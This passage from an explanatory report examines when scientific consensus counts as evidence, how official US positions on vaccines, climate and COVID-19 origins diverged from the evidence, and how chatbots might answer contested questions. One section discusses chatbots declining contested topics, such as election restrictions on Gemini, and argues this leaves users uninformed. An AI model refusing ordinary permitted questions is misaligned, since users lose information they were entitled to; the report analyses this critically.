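Scientists who criticise each other's drafts and build on each other's results are not independent either, yet Miller points out that they usually reach better conclusions than people who work alone. He therefore asks what best explains the whole community's agreement. Its members might be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. They might share a prejudice, or have evidence that misleads them all. Or they might have agreed for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as winning funding. Their agreement is good evidence that they are right if knowledge explains it better than any of these alternatives.

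According to Miller, scientific agreement is likely to be evidence of truth when the scientists share standards of evidence and basic concepts, when several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and when the people who agree are socially diverse. Each condition can be met to varying degrees.

Requiring shared standards and concepts rules out cases where people accept the same wording but mean different things by it. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, for example, delegates adopted a document whose key terms, including "reproductive rights", different groups could interpret differently. Scientists can still reach a consensus without agreeing on every interpretation. Physicists all use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality. Miller limits the consensus to the part they share, so a chatbot could cite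 scientific consensus for the predicted result of an experiment but not for the existence of parallel worlds.

Scientific agreement is stronger evidence of truth when it rests on independent kinds of evidence, as it does in climate science. Thermometer readings, shrinking glaciers and rising seas all indicate warming. The stratosphere has also cooled while the surface has warmed, a pattern that greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not. A fault in one kind of instrument could not produce all of these results.

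Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from a diverse group, because people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to share a bias. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, argues that agreement is good evidence when shared knowledge explains it better than any rival hypothesis does. He holds that this is true of a large, uncoerced group whose members have no common interest or ideology. If five factions each have a 50% chance of accepting a false theory and decide independently, all five will accept it only about 3% of the time.

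Miriam Solomon argues in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that such accidents are more common than they sound. She finds that scientists have often converged on a theory for a mixture of reasons, such as ideology, pride and a taste for simplicity, while a rival theory had successes of its own. Miller thinks that Tucker fails to refute her. The 3% also depends on independence, the assumption that weakened Condorcet's result. If one faction controls the others' research grants, the chance that all five accept the false theory could be close to 50%.

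The historian of science Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that a consensus deserves trust when it has survived scrutiny by a diverse community, because people who are alike tend to overlook the same assumptions. One of her examples is the American physician Edward Clarke, who argued in 1873 that higher education would damage women's fertility. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine, collected evidence from women themselves, and it did not support his claim.

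Oreskes's test is hard for outsiders to apply. They can count the countries and institutions behind a joint statement, but they need inside knowledge to tell whether the critics were heard.

### Hidden disagreement and the value of dissent

Scientists sometimes conceal their disagreements. Miller cites John Beatty's study of a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed strongly about how much radiation was safe, but they hid this because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and because they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader could not tell from the report that they disagreed, and neither could a model trained on it. The geneticists did agree that radiation causes mutations, so the report was misleading mainly about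 how much exposure was safe.

John Stuart Mill gave a more general reason to value dissent. Dissent corrects people when they are wrong and gives them grounds for their opinion when they are right. Solomon goes further and thinks scientists should normally disagree. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the successes in prediction, experiment and technology, which is rare.

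Her argument is mainly about how scientists should divide their effort. A few researchers may do useful work by pursuing a theory that is probably false, but a patient choosing a treatment today should still follow the better evidence. A consensus can also exist despite dissenters. Miller gives the example of the few scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS, a view that the vast majority of scientists dismiss as groundless.

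### Counting papers

Before anyone can defer to a consensus, someone has to establish that it exists. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues rated the abstracts (short summaries) of 11,944 papers on climate change. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of global warming. Of the rest, a now-famous 97% attributed the warming to humans.

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise for papers published since 2012. They took a random sample of 3,000 from the 88,125 that their search returned and removed 282 that were not about the climate itself. Of the remaining 2,718, 845 endorsed human-caused warming, 1,869 took no position and four rejected it. These counts yield very different percentages:

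| What counts as agreement | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not rejecting human-caused warming | 2,714 of 2,718 | 99.85% |
| Endorsing it, among papers that take a position | 845 of 849 | 99.53% |
| Endorsing it, among all papers | 845 of 2,718 | 31% |
| Explicitly stating that humans are the main cause | 19 of 2,718 | 0.7% |

Lynas and colleagues prefer the 99.85% figure. They argue that researchers who doubted the cause of climate change would be unlikely to publish many studies of its effects without raising the question. Similarly, few biologists write that they accept evolution. The argument is good for papers on how warming affects fisheries, but weaker for a paper on measuring polar ice by radar, whose authors had no reason to mention the cause. Anyone who cites the 0.7% as a sign of doubt makes the opposite mistake. The most informative comparison is between the 845 papers that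 endorsed the claim and the four that rejected it.

Many of those 845 papers are about the effects of warming or ways to cut emissions and rely on other research for the cause, so the papers are not all independent tests of the claim. They are good evidence that researchers accept it, but the evidence that it is true comes mainly from the studies that compare possible causes.

Search terms also affect the count. Cook and colleagues searched for "global warming" and "global climate change", while Lynas and colleagues added plain "climate change". Most of the sceptical papers that Lynas and colleagues found would not have appeared under the narrower terms, so the earlier study may have missed some. To find more, Lynas and colleagues used software to select the 1,000 papers most likely to be sceptical from the full 88,125. Only 28 of these rejected human-caused warming, explicitly or by implication.

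### Asking the scientists

Papers show only the views that scientists publish, so the philosopher Peter Vickers set out to ask scientists directly. According to Coda Story, an early trial question about the colour of grass produced almost useless data because the scientists argued over whether grass has a colour or merely reflects light.

In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers and colleagues (2024) describe a larger survey from 2023. They chose a statement that few scientists would dispute: science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. They received 6,807 replies from 30 institutions in 12 countries, and 93.2% agreed.

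Not all of the other 7% doubted that a virus was responsible. One scientist explained that the virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Others may think that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since physicists agreed at about the same rate as everyone else.

Wording probably mattered more. At CONICET, Argentina's leading public research institution, only 78% agreed. Six months later, the researchers asked scientists there about a new statement, in Spanish, that "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of 143 agreed. Only a quarter of those invited replied, so the two groups may have differed, but the new wording is the most likely explanation for most of the change.

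Scoring the replies involves further choices, such as whether to drop neutral ones and whether to count "strongly agree" double. Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against reading a percentage on its own. They suggest using 93% as a baseline, so that a similar figure from a similarly worded survey on climate change would indicate a solid consensus.

A long list of dissenters can still be a small percentage of scientists. The Discovery Institute, a US organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures from dissenting scientists, including engineers and surgeons. By that broad definition, the world has at least 10 million scientists, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. But 500 dissenters who all specialised in the subject could be significant, particularly in a small field.

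### A consensus that geologists abandoned

Judges sometimes point out that medical consensus changes, and people say the same of science in general. How much this should worry a non-expert depends on how strong the abandoned agreement was. One of the best-known reversals concerned continental drift. In 1912, the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had moved, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Many geologists dismissed the idea, partly because he could not explain what force would move a continent. In the 1960s, magnetic patterns in the ocean floor gave strong evidence that new crust was spreading outward from underwater ridges. Within a few years, most geologists accepted that the continents move.

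The agreement against Wegener was never worldwide. Vickers and colleagues note that between the 1930s and 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to regard continental drift as hopeless, while those in countries such as South Africa were more open to it. Some opponents also exaggerated. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky recalled taking a harder line than his "actually more moderate, questioning view" to needle the theory's supporters.

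Historians can only estimate how many geologists rejected continental drift, because no one at the time ran a survey like Vickers's. Such surveys are also missing for claims that scientists came to accept. Vickers told Times Higher Education that no one knows exactly when it became an established fact that smoking causes cancer.

Vickers thinks some claims are now so secure that scientists will never abandon them. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), he proposes that a claim is future-proof if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact without hedging, and their community is large, international and diverse. The claim that smoking causes cancer passes this test, but the rejection of continental drift does not, because it was a regional view.

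The 95% threshold looks too strict after the COVID-19 survey, in which a claim as secure as almost any in medicine received only 93.2% agreement. Vickers's later proposal to compare each survey with a baseline avoids this problem. The requirement that the scientific community be international is easier to apply in hindsight. An American geologist in 1940 could have regarded the South Africans as a fringe and might have concluded that the whole field had rejected continental drift.

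A theory may remain a good guide even after scientists replace it. Miller's example is Newton's physics, which is strictly false but which engineers still use for bridges and satellites. General relativity explains where Newton's equations go wrong. A chatbot that uses those equations to calculate the load on a bridge will get an accurate answer, but one that followed the geologists of 1940 would wrongly deny that Africa and South America were once joined.

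### A proof that needs no poll

Mathematicians can establish a claim before most of them understand why it is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would limit how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Many mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, but nobody accepted that as a substitute for a proof.

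Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the previous ones. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that he did not release a conventional paper containing the proof. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to repeatedly check their work by hand.

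The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
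4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The proof checkers resemble Condorcet's judges, with little correlation between their errors, because different people wrote the programs separately and they are unlikely to share a bug. They are far more reliable than any human judge on a proof of this length. People's judgement still matters for the first item, because a computer cannot decide whether a formal statement expresses what Riemann meant.

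People are taking longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his own computer checks of the Lean proof found no errors. He has also written a 265-page guide for human readers, but the draft of 22 November still relied on the Lean code for the central inequality. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute had yet to recognise the proof. The institute offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, but its rules require general acceptance among mathematicians, which a proof can lack and still be correct.

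A proof checker such as Lean can't settle whether a vaccine is safe. It checks that a conclusion follows from its premises, and in medicine the premises include measurements. It could verify the statistical reasoning in a vaccine trial, but it could not detect that a clinic had failed to record some side effects or that the volunteers were healthier than the general population. Other researchers can repeat the trial, and their result would be evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the first trial. But a second trial may take years, and specialists still have to judge whether it was a fair test.

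## When the official position and the scientific consensus differ

A rule that AI systems must follow the official consensus has to specify which office decides what that consensus is. For vaccines in the United States, the obvious choice would be the CDC. The agency's website stated for years that research showed no link between vaccines and autism (HealthDay, 2025). The agency replaced that statement with its present wording on 19 November 2025, and a chatbot required to follow the CDC would have had to change its answer that day.

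### A standard no study could meet

The CDC's point that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism is true in a narrow sense, but studies cannot rule out any suspected cause entirely. A study can show that an effect is smaller than some figure, and larger studies can lower that figure, but none can bring it to zero. Paul Offit, a paediatrician who directs a vaccine education centre in Philadelphia, replied that studies can "never prove never". In a post quoted by The Atlanta Voice, he wrote that by the same standard the CDC should warn people that chicken nuggets might cause autism.

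The new page also accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support a link (Fitch, 2025, *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism*). The agency announced its own assessment of the causes of autism. In August 2026, nine months after the official position moved away from the evidence, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that research led behind closed doors by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had yet to produce evidence linking vaccines to autism.

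### A schedule with several official versions

The CDC publishes a schedule of recommended childhood vaccines. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, has advised the government on the schedule for more than 60 years. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how ACIP and dozens of other people would typically study a vaccine for one to two years before regulators licensed it.

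Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and appointed replacements. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee, as the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* notes. A parent who asked whether a newborn needed the hepatitis B vaccine, when the mother had tested negative for the virus, would have received a different official answer depending on the month:

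| Date | Federal position |
|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Routine for all newborns |
| December 2025 | The new ACIP votes 8 to 3 to leave it to individual decisions, and the CDC adopts this |
| 5 January 2026 | The CDC removes the vaccine from the routine list for children altogether |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal court suspends both changes |
| 10 August 2026 | The president declares his own list, with hepatitis B again outside the routine group |

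In the March case, Judge Murphy found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing ACIP and by replacing its members without the usual screening. He ruled on how officials had made the decisions, not on whether the decisions were scientifically right. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body of US pediatricians and one of the plaintiffs, continued to recommend routine vaccination against 18 diseases, according to YubaNet.

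The government's vaccine schedule can differ from the AAP's without departing from the science, because recommendations such as vaccinating every newborn are mixed claims. Two countries can accept the same trials and choose differently because one has less of the disease or its hospitals test mothers more reliably. The White House's *DELIVERING GOLD STANDARD CHILDHOOD VACCINE RECOMMENDATIONS FOR AMERICANS* (2026) relies on this kind of argument, noting that comparable countries recommend fewer vaccines and that most keep vaccination rates high without mandates. A shorter schedule is therefore weaker evidence of a break with science than the autism page is.

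Other parts of the August order are harder to defend. The order recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three separate shots once these are available in the country, and giving childhood vaccines at separate visits as far as possible. It cites no study for either recommendation. The president based the list on "consultation with my advisors and review of available scientific evidence". His authority to direct federal agencies doesn't make him competent to judge how far apart a child's injections should be.

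*Executive Order Calls For Fewer Routine Childhood Vaccines, Doctors Push Back* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reported that the order's legal force is unclear. The administration has not appealed the part of the March ruling that restored the old schedule. It is contesting only the block on 13 of Kennedy's appointees, which an appeals court considered in October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reported that ACIP had not met since March and had too few members to issue any recommendations, including on flu shots. A chatbot tied to ACIP's recommendations would by then have had no new ones to repeat. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), published in November on a news site for infectious-disease specialists, quoted advice to check what the CDC publishes against other sources.

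### Which source the chatbots followed

No one appears to have published a systematic test of how chatbots answered after the CDC changed its page. The audit of five chatbots reported by BMJ Future Health (2026) rated a fifth of the answers highly problematic and found that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. But the researchers asked their questions in February 2025, nine months before the page changed. Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blog post that evaluates the new page with research assistance from Claude, agrees with the studies rather than the agency. It is weak evidence of how chatbots answer, because it is a single post that a person commissioned and edited.

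A useful test would be to ask each chatbot two questions: "Do vaccines cause autism?" and "What does the CDC say about vaccines and autism?" Before November 2025, "no link" was a good answer to both. The CDC now says that studies have not ruled out a link. A chatbot that answers "no" to the first question and accurately reports the CDC's new position in answer to the second is following the evidence and is up to date. One that answers "no" and says the CDC agrees is probably relying on old training text. One that answers both questions by saying studies have not ruled out a link is following the agency. Running the test with live search on and then off would show whether finding the CDC's page changes the first answer.

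### Climate: a repeal that left the science alone

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Carbon Brief's *What does Trump’s repeal of US ‘endangerment finding’ mean for climate action?* explains that the agency drew on its own experts, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, and the wider scientific community. This conclusion, known as the endangerment finding, became the legal basis for most federal rules on climate change, including emission limits for cars and power plants.

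When the EPA proposed to repeal the finding in 2025, its scientific argument was that it had too little reliable information to conclude that emissions from new vehicles contribute to a danger. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this argument relied heavily on a draft report that a working group had sent to Energy Secretary Christopher Wright on 27 May 2025. The Energy Department had picked the report's five authors. E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* calls them contrarians, and the department's own career scientists criticised their work.

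The National Academies, which advise the government but are independent of it, responded with a 135-page assessment. They concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009, as E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports. This agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, which said in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

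For several months, "the official US position" on climate could have meant the EPA's finding, which was still in force, the Energy Department's draft report, or the assessment by the government's own scientific advisers. A rule naming the Energy Department as the authority would have put the opinion of five people above the EPA's finding and the advisers' assessment. The department has expertise in energy and employs climate scientists, but the report went through no process that would have made it their collective judgement. E&E News' *Trump guts basis for climate regulation, setting up a courtroom clash* reports that the department had to halt the group's work after a judge said it had broken laws requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced.

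The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 but dropped the scientific argument. It maintained that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to set emission standards in response to global climate change. Pillion (2026) reports in *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* that the agency said this reading of the law meant it could not "resolve remaining scientific controversies". E&E News' *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* suggests that the administration did not want to defend the report's claims in court. Opponents of the repeal can point to a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Act, so the remaining dispute is mainly about the law.

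The EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, but it did not find that the gases are harmless. A chatbot that reported only the repeal would be accurate, yet many readers would think the agency now considers the gases harmless. A system required to give the official scientific position would have to report that the EPA had declined to take one, which is of little use to someone who wants to know about the climate.

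The repeal is also some evidence for official procedures. Public comments and the prospect of a lawsuit led the EPA to drop a weak report, although they could not make it adopt a better one.

### The origin of COVID-19

In March 2020, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not think any laboratory-based explanation of the new virus was plausible. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, Facebook announced that it would remove posts claiming that the virus was man-made. It said these bodies had "debunked" the claim, according to Fox Business' *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*. The following month, a joint team from the WHO and China called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" and favoured transmission from bats through another animal. Critics objected that the investigation lacked transparency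 and access and had not taken the leak theory seriously, according to Al Jazeera's *COVID-19 origin still ‘inconclusive’ after years-long WHO study*.

Facebook lifted its ban in May 2021, less than four months after imposing it. In a statement reproduced in Good Morning America's *Facebook lifts ban on posts claiming COVID-19 was man-made*, the company cited "ongoing investigations" and consultation with public health experts, but no discovery. President Biden and other officials had been calling for further inquiry, so the company seems to have followed official opinion both when it imposed the ban and when it lifted it.

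Facebook's rule was about claims that the virus was man-made. A laboratory can also leak a natural virus that its staff collected from a bat, so a leak does not imply that the virus was man-made. The common memory that the platforms banned a theory that later turned out to be right therefore isn't quite accurate. The WHO later appointed a new group of 27 experts, which examined four hypotheses and reported in June 2025. According to Health Policy Watch, the group found deliberate manipulation of the virus largely unsupported. The claim that Facebook removed may well be false, but Facebook was wrong to treat it as disproved, and to delete posts on that basis, while the evidence was still missing.

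The group concluded that the weight of available evidence suggests the virus came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* notes that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, but China had not supplied them, so the WHO's director-general kept every hypothesis "on the table".

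In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave a natural origin of COVID-19 an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. US intelligence agencies are split. In 2023, four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, while the Federal Bureau of Investigation favoured a laboratory incident with moderate confidence and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. The Central Intelligence Agency came to favour the laboratory explanation in January 2025, also with low confidence. These agencies may have intercepted messages that virologists have never seen, but they use "low confidence" to mean that their information is thin.

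In April 2025, the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information website with a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic. A chatbot told in early 2021 to follow the WHO would have called a leak extremely unlikely, and one told today to follow the White House would have to assert that it happened. The evidence justifies neither answer, and a chatbot would be more accurate if it gave the specialists' rough odds and explained which data are missing.

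### Comparing the possible referees

A rule could name an authority other than a government agency, though the realistic options fail in different ways. One candidate is a systematic review, which follows a plan set in advance for finding studies and judging their quality, then combines their results.

| Referee | Independence | Speed | Coverage | Openness to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Low, since politicians appoint its leaders | Can act within a day, or stop acting | Broad within its remit | High, because one government can replace both leaders and advisers |
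| International body | Moderate, but it depends on member states for money and data | Often years | Global questions, mainly in health and climate | Harder for a single government, though one can withhold evidence |
| National academies | Fairly high, since members elect new members | Weeks to years | Most of science, one study at a time | Moderate, through funding and the choice of questions |
| Expert survey | Depends on who chooses the experts | Weeks to months | Any question with enough specialists | Moderate, through selection and wording |
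| Systematic review | High if the authors have no stake in the result | Often a year or more | Only questions that researchers have studied repeatedly | Low if the authors publish their methods first |

A systematic review has the clearest advantage over an official statement on the question of vaccines and autism. The Cochrane review of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, updated in 2021, found no association with autism, and a health secretary can't change that result by editing a website. But the review doesn't cover a batch recalled yesterday, for which the agency that ordered the recall is the only practical source.

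A scientific panel's slowness is not always a fault. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) quotes a critic who called the WHO group's report on COVID-19 "all but useless" after so many years. But "we cannot tell yet" was the correct answer as long as China withheld the data, and a faster panel would have lacked the same data. The National Academies completed their climate assessment within two months of the EPA's proposal because they could rely on already published research.

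An expert survey is the only option in the table that naturally produces a probability, which suits open questions like the origin of COVID-19. Surveys work less well for settled questions, since even the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 did not get full agreement in Vickers's survey.

Naming several referees would make capture harder, but how much harder depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose a rule required chatbots to state a claim only when the CDC, the WHO and the National Academies all agreed on it. The CDC would then have released every chatbot from the duty to deny that vaccines cause autism when it changed one page of its website in November 2025. If the rule had required only two of the three to agree, the duty would have remained. Regulators would still have to decide which three bodies count, and official bodies can disagree for respectable reasons, as they do over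 whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer.

### The case for an official referee

Many institutions have to act before scientists agree. Insurers need to know which vaccines they must pay for, and under US law that depends partly on ACIP's recommendations. Doctors need a shared standard of care. Judges have to decide cases on subjects they have no training in, and Murphy notes that a court may accept information from official government websites without further proof. He cites an earlier case in which an appeals court relied on the CDC's website.

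Ignoring the official position can also have consequences for the person asking. When the AAP published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned doctors and hospitals that recommendations diverging from the CDC's list "are not shielded from liability" under the law on vaccine injuries. Whether or not he was right about the law, a doctor who asks a chatbot about the schedule needs to know what the official one contains.

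If no official body decides which sources a chatbot should trust, its developer does. A developer that trains its chatbot to trust the AAP over the CDC has made a choice on behalf of millions of users, most of whom will never learn of it. Voters did not elect the developer, and no statute requires it to consult a balanced committee, whereas judges enforced such a statute against both ACIP and the Energy Department's working group. If a developer quietly told its chatbot to follow an anti-vaccine organisation instead, a paediatricians' association might have no grounds to sue.

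This is the best argument for an official referee, and the vaccine case partly supports it. The court suspended the January schedule after ten weeks. But the judges examined procedure, so an agency that consulted a properly chosen committee and still reached a false conclusion might have won. No court has restored the old wording of the autism page. The remedy that protected the schedule also left ACIP without enough members to do its work.

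The comparison with courts and insurers is also weaker than it looks. An insurer must either pay for a vaccine or refuse, so it needs a single list, even an imperfect one. A chatbot can report the CDC's recommended schedule, add that the AAP disagrees, and describe the trials. When a US court accepts a fact from a government website, the opposing party is entitled to argue that it should not have. Someone who asks a chatbot about autism has no such opportunity unless the chatbot mentions that the agency's claim is disputed, and a rule to repeat the official position could forbid the chatbot to mention it.

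Treating an official agency as the authority is easiest to justify for questions about official acts, such as which vaccines are on the schedule, which batch a regulator has recalled or whether the endangerment finding is still in force. The agency's statements on these questions are close to decisive because it performed the act. On whether vaccines cause autism, its statements are only as reliable as the evidence and procedure behind them. A developer can reasonably give the CDC a great deal of weight when an independent committee has examined the studies in public, and much less when the health secretary has dismissed the committee. The developer still has to make this judgement, but it can publish its reasons and sources so that outsiders can object.

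## Ways of answering a contested question

A developer that has chosen which sources to trust still has to decide how its chatbot should use them in a reply. The chatbot could state the scientific consensus as fact, report how expert opinion is divided and how confident the experts are, attribute each claim to its source, give both sides equal space, or decline to answer.

The right way to answer a contested question depends partly on what kind of question it is. "Are people causing global warming?" is an empirical question that climate scientists regard as settled. "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" is only partly empirical. Economists can estimate how far a tax would cut emissions and what it would cost, but the answer also depends on what people today owe to later generations.

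### Two questions answered five ways

| Policy | "Are people causing global warming?" | "Should the government tax carbon emissions?" |
|---|---|---|
| State the consensus as fact | "Yes, mainly by burning fossil fuels." | "Yes. It is the cheapest way to cut emissions." |
| Report the spread of expert opinion | "Almost certainly. Of 849 recent papers that took a position, 845 agreed." | "Most economists think a tax cuts emissions more cheaply than other measures. Whether the cut is worth the cost depends on your values." |
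| Attribute each claim | "The IPCC says human influence has unequivocally warmed the climate. A few scientists blame natural causes." | "More than 3,500 US economists backed a carbon tax in a 2019 statement. Opponents argue that it would hurt families who can't avoid using fuel." |
| Give equal room | "Many scientists blame greenhouse gases. Others point to the sun." | "Supporters say it makes polluters pay. Opponents say it raises household bills." |
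| Decline | "I don't take sides on climate change." | "That is a political question, so I'd rather not answer." |

Stating the consensus gives the clearest answer. A developer can train a model to do this by having evaluators prefer firm replies that match a textbook or an assessment report. On global warming, the reply is short and very probably true. But it gives the user no idea how strong the evidence is, and if the consensus is wrong, every reply that states it will be wrong too. On the carbon tax, the economists' view is about the cheapest way to cut emissions, so a chatbot that answers "yes" has added its own premise that the cut is worth the cost.

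Reporting the spread of opinion avoids this problem and warns the user when experts are divided. The developer needs surveys or reviews, and a well-calibrated model. But good figures exist for few questions, and Vickers and colleagues found that a survey's wording can change them a great deal.

To answer by attribution, the developer gives the model a search tool and tells it to name the source of each claim. The user can then check every sentence, and the developer only has to decide whom to quote, not who is right. But giving the IPCC and a few dissenters one sentence each makes their views seem to carry equal weight. Attributions can also be wrong. Some of the models that Zahraei and colleagues tested reversed a document's claim when summarising it.

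Giving both sides equal room is easy to check, because an evaluator can compare the length and tone of the two halves of the answer. This approach works fairly well for the carbon tax, although it leaves out people who prefer regulation or subsidies to either option. It produces false balance on global warming.

A chatbot can be made to decline a contested question with only an instruction or a filter that recognises the topic. In 2024, Google restricted Gemini from answering many questions about elections. A chatbot that declines can't sway anyone's vote, but the user learns nothing and may conclude that a settled question, such as what causes global warming, is a matter of opinion. In its rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, because refusing implicitly endorses the status quo.

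### Due weight and false balance

Wikipedia's due weight rule falls between stating the consensus and giving all views equal room. An article must represent all the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the public doesn't count.

The policy includes a rough test from Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. If most experts hold a view, editors should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, editors should easily be able to name prominent supporters. A view held by only a tiny minority doesn't belong on Wikipedia, except perhaps in an article about that view. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out the modern belief that it is flat. If space were strictly proportional, the four papers out of 849 that rejected human-caused warming would get fewer than five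 words in a 1,000-word article.

An editor who follows the due weight rule repeats the errors of the sources. An American editor applying it in 1940 would have given continental drift little space, and Wales's test excludes a tiny minority's view even if it is true. Wikipedia accepts this because it leaves overturning a consensus to researchers. The rule also helps little with questions of value, since the number of economists who favour a carbon tax is not evidence about what people owe to later generations.

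Newspapers have often given more weight to dissent than this rule would allow. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined climate coverage in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming.

Coverage that presents both sides of a question can mislead readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013) gave people different news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read an article presenting both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think experts were divided, than those who read only that there was no link. Stating how many experts hold each view may not prevent this. Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read a comment from each side saw less difference between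 near-unanimous panels and divided ones.

Giving both sides equal space can still help people judge a claim correctly if both argue from evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. Participants answered before and after three rounds of discussion with AI advisers. In some sessions, two advisers argued opposite sides using cited sources, and in others, a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one.

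However, the single adviser argued for the false answer about half the time, which is far worse than a decent encyclopaedia. The detailed results make it possible to separate the two cases. After an adviser argued for the truth, about 84% of final answers were right, compared with about 37% after it argued for a falsehood. If an adviser argues for the truth with probability q, the expected accuracy is

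0.84q + 0.37(1 − q),

which exceeds the 70.1% for two advisers once q is above about 0.7. A chatbot would therefore do better to state the consensus where it is right much more often than that, as on human-caused warming, and to present both cases where specialists are closely divided. The estimate is rough, because people might respond differently to an adviser whose record they knew.

### Attribution in the training data

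A chatbot that attributes claims only in its replies leaves the user to weigh them. Bengio and colleagues propose training the system to weigh claims itself, using text relabelled in the form "A asserts x". Whether A asserted x has a definite answer even when x is contested or only looks like a factual claim. For example, "Red is the best colour" expresses a preference, but a particular person either said it or did not.

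For each such record, the system must consider "x is true" as one possible explanation of why A said x. It then estimates the probability of each explanation from the rest of the data.

For example, the data would include both the earlier and the present wording of the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. The wording could have changed because of new evidence of a link or because of new leadership. Since the data would show Kennedy's appointment and no new evidence of a link, the change should barely alter the probability that vaccines cause autism. Agreement among researchers who had tested the claim in different ways would count for much more.

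The system can therefore use the consensus as evidence without assuming it is true. Bengio and colleagues say it would weigh rival scientific theories by how well they fit direct observations. In principle, such a system could have rated continental drift more highly than American geologists did in 1940, since Wegener's evidence was already in print. Nobody would have to draw up a list of contested topics, because the system would treat almost all ordinary text as evidence in the same way.

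The proposal assumes that facts will usually be the simplest common explanation of what many sources say. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to test this. The assumption could fail when everyone makes the same mistake, as Krestnikov's experiments suggest.

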